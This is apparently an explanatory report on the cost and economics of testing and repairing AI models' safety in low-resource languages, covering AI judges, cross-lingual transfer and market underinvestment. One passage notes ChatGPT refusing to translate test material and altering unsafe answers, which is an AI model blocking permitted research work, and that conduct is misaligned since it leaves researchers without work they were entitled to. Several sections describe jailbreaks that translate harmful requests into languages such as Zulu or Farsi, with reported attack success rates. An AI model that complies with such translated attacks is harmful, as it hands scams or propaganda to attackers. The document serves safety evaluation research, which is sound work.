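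Requests written by native speakers may not cost more than translated ones. Writing 700 requests would take about 117 hours at the Singapore challenge's pace of ten minutes per usable example. Since annotators there rejected 40 percent of submissions, reviewers would read about 1,160 drafts. At the budget's wages, with three to five minutes of review per draft, writing and review would cost about $3,300 to $11,500, compared with $3,465 to $20,300 for translating and checking. The comparison is rough because the Singapore participants wrote short prompts about stereotypes, and a convincing request about money laundering may take longer to write.

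Mustafa and Wu nonetheless describe native collection as expensive and hard to scale. Their example is AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages that more than 20 institutions worked to build. Recruiting and coordinating so many people may have been harder than paying for their hours. A Hausa score from a native-written test is also hard to compare with an English one when the requests differ.

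The budget leaves out the computing and engineering time for the tuning itself, for which no public price exists, and the separate filters that many developers add. It covers only written text in one standard form of the language. However, list prices overstate what a developer pays to run its own model.

Testing whether a model helps with weapons or advanced cyberattacks would cost far more. The Frontier Model Forum says these tests should measure how much the model helps users beyond what they could already find in the same language. That takes experts and a separate comparison for each language. The test requests can be dangerous, so translators need vetting, and export-control law may limit who can see the material. The Forum therefore suggests full tests for a few priority languages, basic tests for others and a minimum standard for the rest. It recommends testing more languages for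 attacks on a model's safeguards, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

At the budget's prices, testing, repairing and retesting 50 languages would cost about $300,000 to $2.7 million.

### Machine-translated tests

Translation is the largest cost in both columns, so machine translation is the obvious way to save money. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 tests, 27 of safety and 10 of general ability. Native speakers wrote all the material for only eight. Two consisted entirely of translations from English, two were entirely machine-generated, and the other 25 mixed methods.

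Uncorrected machine translation can be very poor. LinguaSafe, a safety test, reports errors in 71 percent of its Bengali translations and 36 percent of its Malay ones. After a language model adapted the text and people refined it, the error rates fell to 12 and 3 percent. This improvement relied partly on the human labour that machine translation is supposed to save.

How much a developer saves by using machine translation depends on how long the corrections take. If three minutes per request is enough, the checking time already in the low budget covers the corrections, and the developer saves the full $2,800. Cantonese needed much heavier editing in the joint exercise. At ten minutes per request and $19 an hour, corrections cost about $2,200, compared with $3,465 for human translation and checking, a saving of about a third. Machine translation tends to be worst in languages with little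 data, so the saving is likely to be smallest for those languages.

Some translation tools also interfere with the test. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, reports that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe material and sometimes changed the unsafe answers. The team switched to Baidu Translate but still had to drop a category on sensitive topics because suitable answers differed too much between the two languages.

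A correct translation can also miss how people speak. IndoSafety, a test for Indonesia, found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. ChatGPT gave harmful answers 53 percent of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese test whose trick requests draw on local values, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 percent on two simpler Chinese tests. FLAMES was also more deliberately adversarial, so local content explains only part of that difference.

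An uncorrected machine-translated test is still useful for deciding which languages to look at first, because a bad score is a reason to pay for a better test. The translation may have garbled the requests, though, so a good score is weak evidence of safety.

Better tests are feasible in many of these languages. Nine of the ten general-ability tests that Mustafa and Wu reviewed focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety tests. Several of the ability tests come from established research networks, such as Masakhane in Africa, whose members could also write and check safety requests.

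### AI judges

Using an AI judge instead of human graders cuts the cost of testing each new release from $705 to $40 in the low budget, and from $8,200 to $1,900 in the high one.

In the joint exercise's Japanese tests, the judge found far fewer unacceptable answers than people did. Vij and colleagues report verdicts on 400 answers from each of the two models. For the first model, people found 81 unacceptable answers and the judge found 41, so a test relying on the judge would have reported an unsafe-response rate of 10 percent instead of 20. For the second, people found 30 and the judge found 11, so the rate would have been under 3 percent instead of 7.5.

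Measuring the judge's miss rate once is not enough to correct for this, because the rate can differ between models. The judge caught 51 percent of the first model's unacceptable answers but only 37 percent of the second's. Correcting the second model's score with the first model's catch rate gives 5.4 percent, which is closer than 3 percent but still too low.

The judge was more useful for sorting answers. In this Japanese data, human graders agreed with every "unacceptable" verdict and accepted every answer the judge had labelled a refusal. All the missed harm was among the 531 of 800 answers the judge had labelled acceptable and not a refusal. Graders could have skipped the other third, saving about $2,100 per release in the high budget. However, they could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

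This shortcut would not work in every language. In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes marked safe answers as unsafe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It also gave opposite verdicts on English and Farsi versions of a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The gunslinger was called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

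Judges have probably improved since the joint exercise, which ran until February 2025 and whose testers chose their judge partly for its low cost. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used in 2026 agreed closely with human graders. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports that its ranking of training methods stayed consistent when two newer models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, regraded the answers. This supports comparisons between methods, but judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they agree with a speaker of Javanese.

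The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating a judge separately in each language. This is affordable. If people graded all 700 answers in the first test and only 100 for each later release, testing a release would cost about $135 to $2,800. A sample of 100 would be enough to detect a judge that misses half of a fairly unsafe model's harmful answers, but it could easily be too small to detect a judge that has become slightly worse.

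### Cross-lingual transfer

The cheapest repair would be one that developers make in a few large languages and that carries over to all the others. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better answers, is meant to do this. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses two copies of the same model, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher gets a harmful request in, say, Bengali, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student gets only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's, with extra weight on the words that decide whether an answer is a refusal. The method doesn't require anyone to write example answers in any language.

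The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail for one of the two versions of the method. These rates include incomprehensible answers as well as harmful ones.

| Language | Included in training? | Llama-3-8B, before and after | Qwen-3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0%, then 0.6% | 22.2%, then 4.8% |
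| Korean | No | 17.5%, then 1.9% | 13.3%, then 2.9% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4%, then 11.1% | 19.7%, then 17.5% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5%, then 6.0% | 94.9%, then 63.8% |

The Llama results are impressive, and the other version of the method reduced the Swahili figure to 4.1 percent. Llama's scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, whereas several other training methods lowered them sharply. But these tests would not detect needless refusals.

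Of Qwen's 63.8 percent in Swahili, 57.1 points were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe, so the result mostly reflects poor Swahili rather than poor safety. Javanese is more worrying. The paper describes invalid answers as negligible for Qwen outside Swahili, so most of the remaining 17.5 percent in Javanese was harmful. On a second set of requests, Qwen's rate in Javanese fell from 18.0 to 3.6 percent, so whether the repair carried over depended on the test.

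Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They examined the models' internal states (the numbers a model computes while reading a request), not the models' answers.

In English, harmful requests shift a model's internal state in a consistent direction, which earlier research links to refusing. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of that shift also appears in another language:

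*retained share = (English shift · other-language shift) ÷ (English shift · English shift)*

The dot is a multiplication that gives a large positive number when two shifts point the same way, zero when they are unrelated and a negative number when they point in opposite directions. The retained share would be 100 percent if harmful Hausa requests moved the model exactly as English ones do. Across three models and four languages, it was below 10 percent, and often negative, in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 27 percent for Swahili on Llama.

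Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made little difference. The shifts for the literal and localised versions had a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. So for these models, the main problem seems to be the language rather than unfamiliar cultural references.

The retained share is an indirect measure. It wouldn't detect a model that refuses Hausa requests through an internal route unlike the English one, which could happen. A 27 percent share also doesn't mean a model is safe, since Llama-3-8B gave bad answers to 69.5 percent of the Swahili requests before self-distillation. Both papers used small models, and transfer may be stronger in the much larger ones that most people use.

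The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Oppong and colleagues measured what carries over from English without further training, while the self-distillation researchers measured what carries over after training designed for that purpose. The results are consistent in Swahili, the only language both papers tested. Llama retained part of the English signal, and self-distillation worked well on it. An earlier Qwen model retained none, and self-distillation left Qwen-3-8B unable to give valid answers to most of the Swahili requests. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the best transfer result comes from an unusually favourable combination of model and language. Testing self-distillation in Hausa, Twi and Amharic would show whether it also works where almost nothing carries over without further training.

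If safety tuning transferred strongly between languages, the economic problem would be much smaller. A developer would pay for tuning in a few large languages, where revenue easily covers it, and Twi speakers would benefit at almost no extra cost. The number of speakers and their incomes would then matter much less.

Training examples are a small part of the budget, at $190 to $6,600, while the first test costs $5,250 to $38,500. Transfer therefore saves a lot only if it is reliable enough that a developer can leave some languages untested. Suppose a developer tunes a model in English and wants it to be safe in 50 other languages. Testing them all costs about $260,000 to $1.9 million, and testing ten costs a fifth of that. If the ten are chosen at random and all pass, as many as 11 of the other 40 could still be unsafe, since a random choice would miss all 11 about 6 percent of the time.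 The developer can do better by choosing the ten languages where transfer is most likely to fail, such as those nearly absent from the training data. If the model is safe in those, it is probably safe in most of the others.

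## Why developers may spend too little on small-market languages

A $30,000 safety test in Hausa can lose money for the developer that pays for it and still be worth more than that in total to the people it affects. Economists call it underinvestment when nobody pays for such a test. Low spending is not always underinvestment, because some tests cost more than they are worth to everyone combined.

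### The developer's decision

A developer that looks only at its own accounts pays for a test when

*R + L + W > K*

K is the cost of testing the model in a language, fixing the problems found and retesting. R is the profit from customers the developer gains or keeps because the model is safer in that language. L is the legal liability and loss of reputation the developer avoids. W is the value of fixing a weakness that anyone can exploit by translating a request into the language.

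The benefit to the public is larger:

*R + L + W + U + T + S*

U is the harm that users avoid beyond what they pay for, and it matters most where people pay little or nothing. T is the harm that third parties, such as potential scam victims, avoid. S is the value of knowledge that other developers can reuse, including translated requests and grading rules. Underinvestment occurs when R + L + W + U + T + S exceeds K but R + L + W does not.

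The terms can overlap. If a court would make the developer compensate a scam victim, the compensation belongs in L, and only the uncompensated harm belongs in T. A repair can also make a model less useful, which reduces U. *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures that loss as the share of comparisons in which the model gave the more helpful answer before safety training. If that share were 60 percent in Bengali and 52 percent in English, the loss would be eight percentage points larger in Bengali.

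### Icelandic, Hausa and Warlpiri

The example below sets K at $30,000, near the middle of the earlier budget's $6,145 to $53,300 range. It compares Icelandic, Hausa and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of central Australia with about 3,000 speakers. The benefit figures are invented and cover one year, so the example shows how the terms combine rather than what any real test is worth.

In this example, a $20 monthly subscription brings in $120 of profit a year. The model has 35,000 paying customers who use it in their own language in Icelandic, 9,000 in Hausa and ten in Warlpiri. Including free users, there are 100,000 for Icelandic, 900,000 for Hausa and 300 for Warlpiri. The test and repair keep 1 percent of the paying customers from leaving. For every 10,000 users, paying or free, the repair also prevents one $300 loss to a user and one $300 loss to someone else.

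| | Icelandic | Hausa | Warlpiri |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: profit from customers kept | $42,000 | $10,800 | $12 |
| L: liability and reputational loss avoided | $5,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| W: translation weakness closed | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Developer's gain** | **$48,000** | **$13,800** | **$12** |
| U: harm to users avoided | $3,000 | $27,000 | $9 |
| T: harm to third parties avoided | $3,000 | $27,000 | $9 |
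| S: knowledge that others can reuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| **Public benefit** | **$64,000** | **$77,800** | **$1,030** |
| K: cost | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Outcome | Tested anyway | Worth testing but untested | Not worth a full test |

Only Hausa is a case of underinvestment. This result is fairly robust, since the Hausa test would still be worth its cost if harm were only an eighth as common as assumed. But it depends on counting a $300 loss equally everywhere. Economists often value harm by what people would pay to avoid it, which gives less weight to the poor, even though $300 is about three months' income for an average Nigerian and less than two days' for an average Icelander.

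The Icelandic result depends more on what customers would have done without the test. Most Icelandic speakers read English well, and if the 350 customers would have switched to English instead of leaving, R falls to zero and the test is no longer worth its cost to anyone. If they would have left for a rival's chatbot, the developer still gains $48,000, but much of that is the rival's loss. The developer might then pay for a test that is worth less than $30,000 to society.

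A full test in Warlpiri would cost about 30 times its benefit. A Warlpiri speaker who spent an afternoon trying a few dozen requests would cost about $200, which the benefit easily covers. Early effort also tends to achieve the most. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a firm's costs from using an AI model as

*a + b ÷ n^β*

where n is the amount of safety training data, b ÷ n^β is the part of the cost that more data can reduce, and a is the part that it cannot. If β is 0.5, going from 100 examples to 400 halves the reducible part. Adding the same 300 examples to 10,000 reduces it by 1.5 percent.

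The outcomes also depend on the budget, K. If K were at the bottom of its range, the developer would test Hausa out of its own commercial interest. At the top of the range, it would drop Icelandic as well as Hausa, even though the public benefit of testing Icelandic would still exceed the cost.

### Weaknesses that translation opens to everyone

The best reason to expect developers to test small languages without outside pressure is that an English speaker with a translation program can exploit any weakness in a model's safety in those languages. Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), describe a case from OpenAI's own testing in which a model refused to write recruitment propaganda for terrorist groups in English but complied in Farsi. Propaganda or malicious code obtained this way can do harm in the developer's main market,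 where its reputation and legal exposure are greatest.

W is nevertheless small in the example because attackers need only one weak language. If a model is weak in 50 languages and the developer repairs 49, a determined attacker will use the last one. Repairing Hausa therefore achieves little unless it is the last weak language, in which case it could achieve a great deal. A developer worried about attackers has to deal with many languages together. Even at the top of the earlier budget, 50 languages would cost $2.7 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

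A developer may also find a cheaper safeguard, such as automatically translating every request into English and screening the translation. That could stop a Hausa request for help with a bomb, but it would do less about harms that depend on local meaning. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of *uso*, the Basque word for "dove", which people often use as a homophobic insult. A filter that screens only the English translation would miss the insult. The danger of translated attacks gives developers a good reason to guard against severe misuse in many languages, but little reason to learn what counts as a slur or a scam in each one.

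### Fixed costs and small markets

When a product has a large fixed cost, companies prefer customers who can jointly cover it. The best-known evidence comes from medicines. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn tested whether a larger market leads to more new drugs. They based their measure of market size on the ageing of the American baby-boom generation rather than on sales, because a good drug can itself increase sales. They held constant how much people of each age use each type of drug, then calculated how much changes in the population alone would have enlarged or shrunk each market.

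A 1 percent increase in the potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. The same increase also went with growth of about 4 percent in the actual market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales.

Their theoretical model also shows how a large group of people can get nothing:

*rate of new drugs = (research productivity × profit per dollar of patients' income × patients' total income) − interest rate*

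If the result is negative, companies do no research and the rate is zero. The patients' total income matters, not their number. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that this is why companies do too little research on malaria.

Later estimates are lower. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, find that a 10 percent larger market brings only about 2.5 percent more new drugs. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied the decade after Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began covering prescriptions. They found no effect of market size on biomedical research. Larger markets seem to attract more products, but the strength of the effect is uncertain, and it may not extend to the research behind those products.

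Research on language technology shows a similar pattern. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the approximate economic output of a language's users predicted how many research papers the language gets much better than the number of users did. This is only suggestive evidence that money drives the technology, because the two measures are closely related and this result concerns research papers rather than products.

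Blasi and colleagues also propose a way to score how well technology serves the world's languages. They rate its quality in each language from 0 to 1 and average the ratings, using these weights:

*weight of a language = speakers^τ ÷ the sum of speakers^τ over all languages*

Every person counts equally when τ is 1, and every language counts equally when τ is 0. In a world with only Hausa and Warlpiri, Hausa would have 99.997 percent of the weight in the first case and half in the second. The worked example counts people equally, so someone who thinks that each language matters in its own right could reasonably reject its conclusion about Warlpiri. Blasi and colleagues name Warlpiri among the languages that would gain priority if languages counted more equally.

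The comparison with medicines is limited because developing a drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a language test costs tens of thousands. To recover $30,000, the developer in the example has to keep 250 subscribers for a year, or about one Hausa speaker in 376,000. Market size easily explains why nobody would pay for a full test in Warlpiri, but it is a weaker explanation for Hausa, where the larger problem is probably that safety testing attracts so few customers.

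A market that is small today may also grow. Acemoglu and Linn found that the number of drugs with new active ingredients responds to both the current size of the market and its size five years ahead. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, they infer that companies look 10 to 20 years ahead. An AI developer has less need to look that far ahead because it can test a model in Hausa within months. It can wait until Hausa speakers have more money, and a test of today's model will be useless by then. Expected growth is a better reason to invest early in things that last, such as a set of test requests, a group of trained graders or a good reputation among the first users.

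### Customers who might leave

An improvement earns a company more only if it attracts customers, keeps some who would have left, or lets the company raise its price. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence argued that a monopoly can therefore choose the wrong level of quality, because its prices reflect what quality is worth to customers who are close to leaving but not to those who would stay anyway.

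A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Half use it in Hausa. They would stay in any case, and each would value a safety repair for Hausa at $5 a month. The other half use it in English, wouldn't value the repair, and would leave if the price rose. The repair is worth $2,500 a month to the Hausa users, but the developer earns nothing extra if it makes the repair and keeps the price at $20. If it raises the price to $25, it loses the English users and its monthly revenue falls from $20,000 to $12,500.

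The effect can also work in the other direction. If the people deciding whether to subscribe are mostly Hausa speakers trying their first AI service, the developer has more reason to please them than their share of its current revenue suggests. This could become more common as AI use spreads in poorer countries.

The theory does not show how large the distortion is. In *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, Weyl applied Spence's argument to platforms, which are businesses that connect different groups of users. In a comment on that paper, Tan and Wright (2018) pointed out that its formulas describe only the incentive to change a price slightly; the total distortion can be very different.

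A related problem affects anything that is expensive to make but free to copy. Suppose ten customers value an improvement at $1, $2 and so on up to $10, for a total of $55. A seller that must charge everyone the same price can earn at most $30, by charging $5 to six of them or $6 to five. It will therefore not spend $40 on the improvement, even though the improvement is worth $55 to the customers.

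Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, prove a general version of this for digital goods. Their monopolist invests too little in its best product and deliberately gives some buyers a weakened version, even though supplying the full one would cost no more. A chatbot company that gives free users a smaller, less safe model may be doing something similar, though running a larger model does cost more. In their theory, competition gives more buyers the full version but also makes that version worse, because rivals drive the price of the second-best product to zero, which reduces investment in the best one even further.

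### Safety that buyers cannot see

Even customers who would pay for safety in Hausa cannot easily tell which chatbot has it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed with used cars how badly this can affect a market. In a simple version, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $1,000, owners sell only the cars they value at less than that. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

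The market for chatbots has not collapsed like this, because users can judge much of what they are buying. A Hausa speaker soon notices whether the answers are fluent and useful, but may never make a harmful request and so cannot tell whether the model would refuse one. Developers therefore have more reason to improve fluency than safety. Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge sellers as a group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. If Hausa speakers form one opinion of all AI chatbots, a developer that makes its own chatbot safer shares the credit with its competitors.

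Brands reduce this problem, since a company with a good reputation risks damaging it. Business customers also reduce it, since they can run their own tests. A Nigerian bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, has a strong interest in what the chatbot tells customers in Hausa.

Tsoy's model covers this kind of customer. One developer sells an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms directly bear the cost of such accidents, but the developer can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model. It may still invest too little, because the firms keep part of the gain. Suppose a Hausa repair costs $30,000 and saves ten banks $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. A developer that can negotiate only half of that saving in fees receives $25,000, so it does not make the repair.

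In Tsoy's model, competition has the opposite effect from the one Dall'Ara and Sartori describe. Firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot helps each of them against its rivals. The ten banks might therefore each pay for their own Hausa safety work. That would protect their customers, but the banks would pay ten times for much the same work. It would not protect people who use the chatbot directly, or the victims of scams written with it.

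### Weak liability

Developers rarely have to pay for all the harm their models do. If they had to, T would become part of L and they would have a reason to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

Scams in small-market languages have all of these features. A woman in Kano who loses $300 to a convincing message in Hausa would have to learn that an AI model wrote it, find out which one, and sue a company on another continent. If one victim in 100 managed this and recovered the full amount, the $27,000 of harm to third parties in the worked example would cost the developer $270. Better courts would only partly close the gap between languages, because damages for lost earnings are lower where wages are lower.

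Competition can also raise the cost of a test. The same report warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. For a model that earns $1 million in profit a day, a one-day delay costs as much as 33 tests at $30,000 each. K is therefore much higher if the developer must finish the Hausa test before release. Testing after release avoids the delay, but in the meantime Hausa speakers have a model that hasn't been tested in their language.

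### Waiting for somebody else to pay

A published set of test requests is a public good. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that data and tests in low-resource languages therefore have a free-rider problem, because a company that pays for them cannot keep the benefit to itself.

A set of translated requests and grading rules in Hausa would cost about $17,000 at the middle of the earlier budget's range. If five developers would each gain $10,000 from having the set, their combined gain of $50,000 would exceed its cost. But no developer would spend $17,000 alone to gain $10,000, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish a set.

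Free riding affects only the part of a test that others can reuse, since each developer still has to run the test on its own model and grade the answers. Running and grading cost $705 to $8,200 per release in the budget, less than the $13,800 a year that the developer in the example gains from a safe model in Hausa. Once a good set of requests exists, the developer might keep testing at its own expense if it releases few models a year and needs few repairs.

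Universities could supply the shared part, but their incentives are weak too. Nicholas and Bhatia looked at 5,290 papers from the main professional association for language technology. Of these, 4,720 named no language in their abstracts, which almost always means the paper is about English. Another 311 named English, and 27 named German, the next most common. Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages do not attract more citations.

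Academic credit can still be enough to motivate contributors when the task is small and well defined. UniMorph, a shared collection of word forms, has helped researchers test word-building software in over 140 languages. Contributors earn a publication, and the work requires knowledge of a language more than money. Writing a few hundred harmful requests and grading rules in Hausa is a similar task.

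### When people are scarcer than money

A developer sometimes can't buy a good test even if it wants to, though each of these explanations assumes it can. Peppin and colleagues report that Aya, Cohere Labs' volunteer project to build multilingual data and models, had 35 motivated Burmese contributors at the start but lost them when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Its Armenian coordinator also left because of a conflict, and a larger budget would not have solved either problem.

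*Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua who build language tools or systems that detect harmful content. The specialists argued that a shortage of data does not fully explain poor moderation in these languages, and that companies invest little in markets that bring little profit. Their field would receive the extra investment, but they also know its obstacles first-hand.

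A developer could find out whether low pay or a shortage of expertise is limiting its hiring by offering more money. If it doubles its rate for Hausa graders and qualified people apply, pay was the obstacle. If the jobs stay empty, the obstacle is a shortage of expertise, at least for now. Over several years the two are hard to separate, because few people train for work they don't expect to be paid for.

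Scarce expertise also forces a choice between languages. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Schlaepfer (2026), a former Swiss diplomat, argues that market forces have not closed the language gap and are unlikely to. He thinks that calling for investment in thousands of languages is hardly practical, and that governments should agree on how to choose the languages where investment would do the most good.

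### Evidence from content moderation

Social media companies faced the same decision earlier, when they chose how much staff and software to devote to handling harmful posts in each language. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) notes that Facebook's hate-speech detection worked in only 40 languages, and that many of the languages it didn't cover were spoken in developing countries where online incitement can be especially dangerous.

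The following year, Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. According to the New York Times, they showed that 87 percent of Facebook's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had only about 10 percent of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers. North America brought in nearly half of the company's revenue, which can explain much of the imbalance but not all of it.

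The European Union's Digital Services Act now provides better evidence by requiring large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares those numbers for six companies with estimates of how much people post in each language. On X, formerly Twitter, Spanish and Arabic get 7 percent of English's allocation and Portuguese gets 9 percent, according to The Media Leader, a trade publication.

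A fixed cost cannot explain these gaps. One moderator can read only so many posts, so a company that wanted to protect each language equally would hire roughly in proportion to the number of posts. Lower revenue could be part of the reason, since many people who post in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic live in countries where advertisers pay less. But it does not explain why Italian has about as many moderators on X as Bulgarian despite having 78 times as many posts. X may keep a minimum team for some languages and largely ignore demand beyond that.

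YouTube is an exception. It has more moderators per post for most of the languages it covers than for English. Companies with similar business models can evidently make very different choices, so low spending in a small market is partly a matter of policy.

TikTok's figures fit the worked example better. In the first half of 2024, it had 6,354 moderators in the EU, but only six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024). Most Maltese and Irish speakers also use English, so TikTok probably loses few of them by not having moderators for Maltese or Irish.

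Legal liability may also affect spending. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the moderators Twitter reported for late 2023 could have reviewed about 25 percent of the platform's hateful content in German and 1 percent in Spanish. Germany had for years threatened platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros for failing to remove illegal posts. But Germany is also a rich advertising market, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the law.

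The data behind such comparisons are still poor. The EU introduced a standard format for the reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first ones from eight platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in all eight. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Errors of that size make it risky to calculate moderators per user, but they don't affect comparisons between the number of moderators and the number of posts.

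AI developers probably face less pressure than social media platforms did. A journalist who reads Amharic can find hateful posts on Facebook and report on them. But usually only one person sees a chatbot's harmful answer in Amharic, and the developer may be the only other party with a record of it.

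## How quickly a test of one model goes out of date

The worked example for Icelandic, Hausa and Warlpiri covered one year of costs and benefits, but a safety score often goes out of date in less than a year. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT six months after releasing it, and researchers have published scores for models that the developer had already retired.

### What changes and what lasts

Every score belongs to one version of a model. A dated name such as gpt-4-0613 refers to a fixed version, so other people can tell which version a tester used. A name such as chatgpt-4o-latest refers to whatever version the developer currently offers, so a Hausa score recorded under that name can go out of date without anyone noticing.

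Developers also change the filters around a model. OpenAI shut down its text-moderation filter in October 2025 and told customers to use a newer one, according to *Deprecations*, its list of the products it retires. A score for a chatbot with the old filter may not hold for the same chatbot with the new one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers can tell which one caused a failure. The model's own score also lasts longer, because changing the filter doesn't affect it.

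The AI judge can change too. When Zhang and colleagues graded the same answers with two different judges, GPT-5.2 rated 6.6 percent of GPT-4o mini's answers unsafe and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 9.7 percent unsafe. A developer that switched judges between two releases could mistake the difference between the judges for a decline in safety.

Testers can't always keep using the same AI judge. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used three AI judges to grade answers in English and Korean, and took the majority verdict. One was OpenAI's o4-mini, which OpenAI planned to shut down in October 2026, five months after the paper came out. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the planned closing date for its platform for building and running tests, so customers who kept tests there had to move them.

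Test requests go out of date more slowly, but they can leak into training data, and people invent new slang and scams. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) describe a set of 2,951 requests written directly in Albanian. They warn that it covers only the standard language, without slang or the Gheg and Tosk dialects, and that it will need regular additions as new harms and methods of attack appear.

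Most of the test requests should remain usable for years. A request in Albanian for help buying an illegal weapon can test next year's model as well as this year's. Grading rules, written procedures and the skills of trained reviewers also last.

A test can stay in use for years. MultiJail dates from 2023, and three papers from May 2026 used it. It also still contains its original mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 requests, it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a request for advice on how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online, which a model should answer.

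### What happened to the 79 percent result

The best-known score in this field comes from a 2023 paper, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages and sent the translations to GPT-4, and people graded the answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English. The paper's headline figure for low-resource languages was 79 percent.

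The 79 percent figure is the share of requests that worked in at least one of four languages. The rates were 53 percent in Zulu, 43 percent in Scots Gaelic, 29 percent in Hmong and 16 percent in Guarani, an average of 35 percent. The combined figure is the right one for an attacker who can try all four languages, but it overstates the risk in any one of them. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of the answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified or translated the request instead of responding to it.

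Yong and colleagues tested gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut this version down on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown.

Papers from 2026 still give the result a prominent place. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and opens its discussion of safety risks with it. Zaghouani and colleagues write in the present tense that translation "bypasses GPT-4's safety guardrails 79% of the time". Neither passage mentions that the figure combines four languages. Lemofouet and colleagues call the result early evidence, which is fair, but a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the models people use today.

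OpenAI's newer models are much better at resisting harmful requests that have simply been translated into another language. Marx and Dunaiski sent translated requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and both gave harmful answers at most 10 percent of the time in Zulu, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4. They used only 47 requests, so the true rate could be around 20 percent, but it is very unlikely to be 53. In a larger test by Zhang and colleagues, three small GPT models averaged between 4.2 and 6.6 percent across ten languages. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was slightly safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

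None of these tests repeats the 2023 one, because the requests and most of the languages differ. They also report each language separately or average over languages. Suppose a model failed on 5 percent of requests in each of four languages. Depending on how much those failures overlapped, an attacker who tried all four languages would succeed with 5 to 20 percent of requests, still far below 79 percent.

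*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares its own rate of 9.3 percent with the 79 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that two more years of safety training explain the fall. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 9.3 percent is an average over single languages and the matching figure from 2023 is 35 percent. The 9.3 percent also comes from a Meta model rather than a successor to GPT-4.

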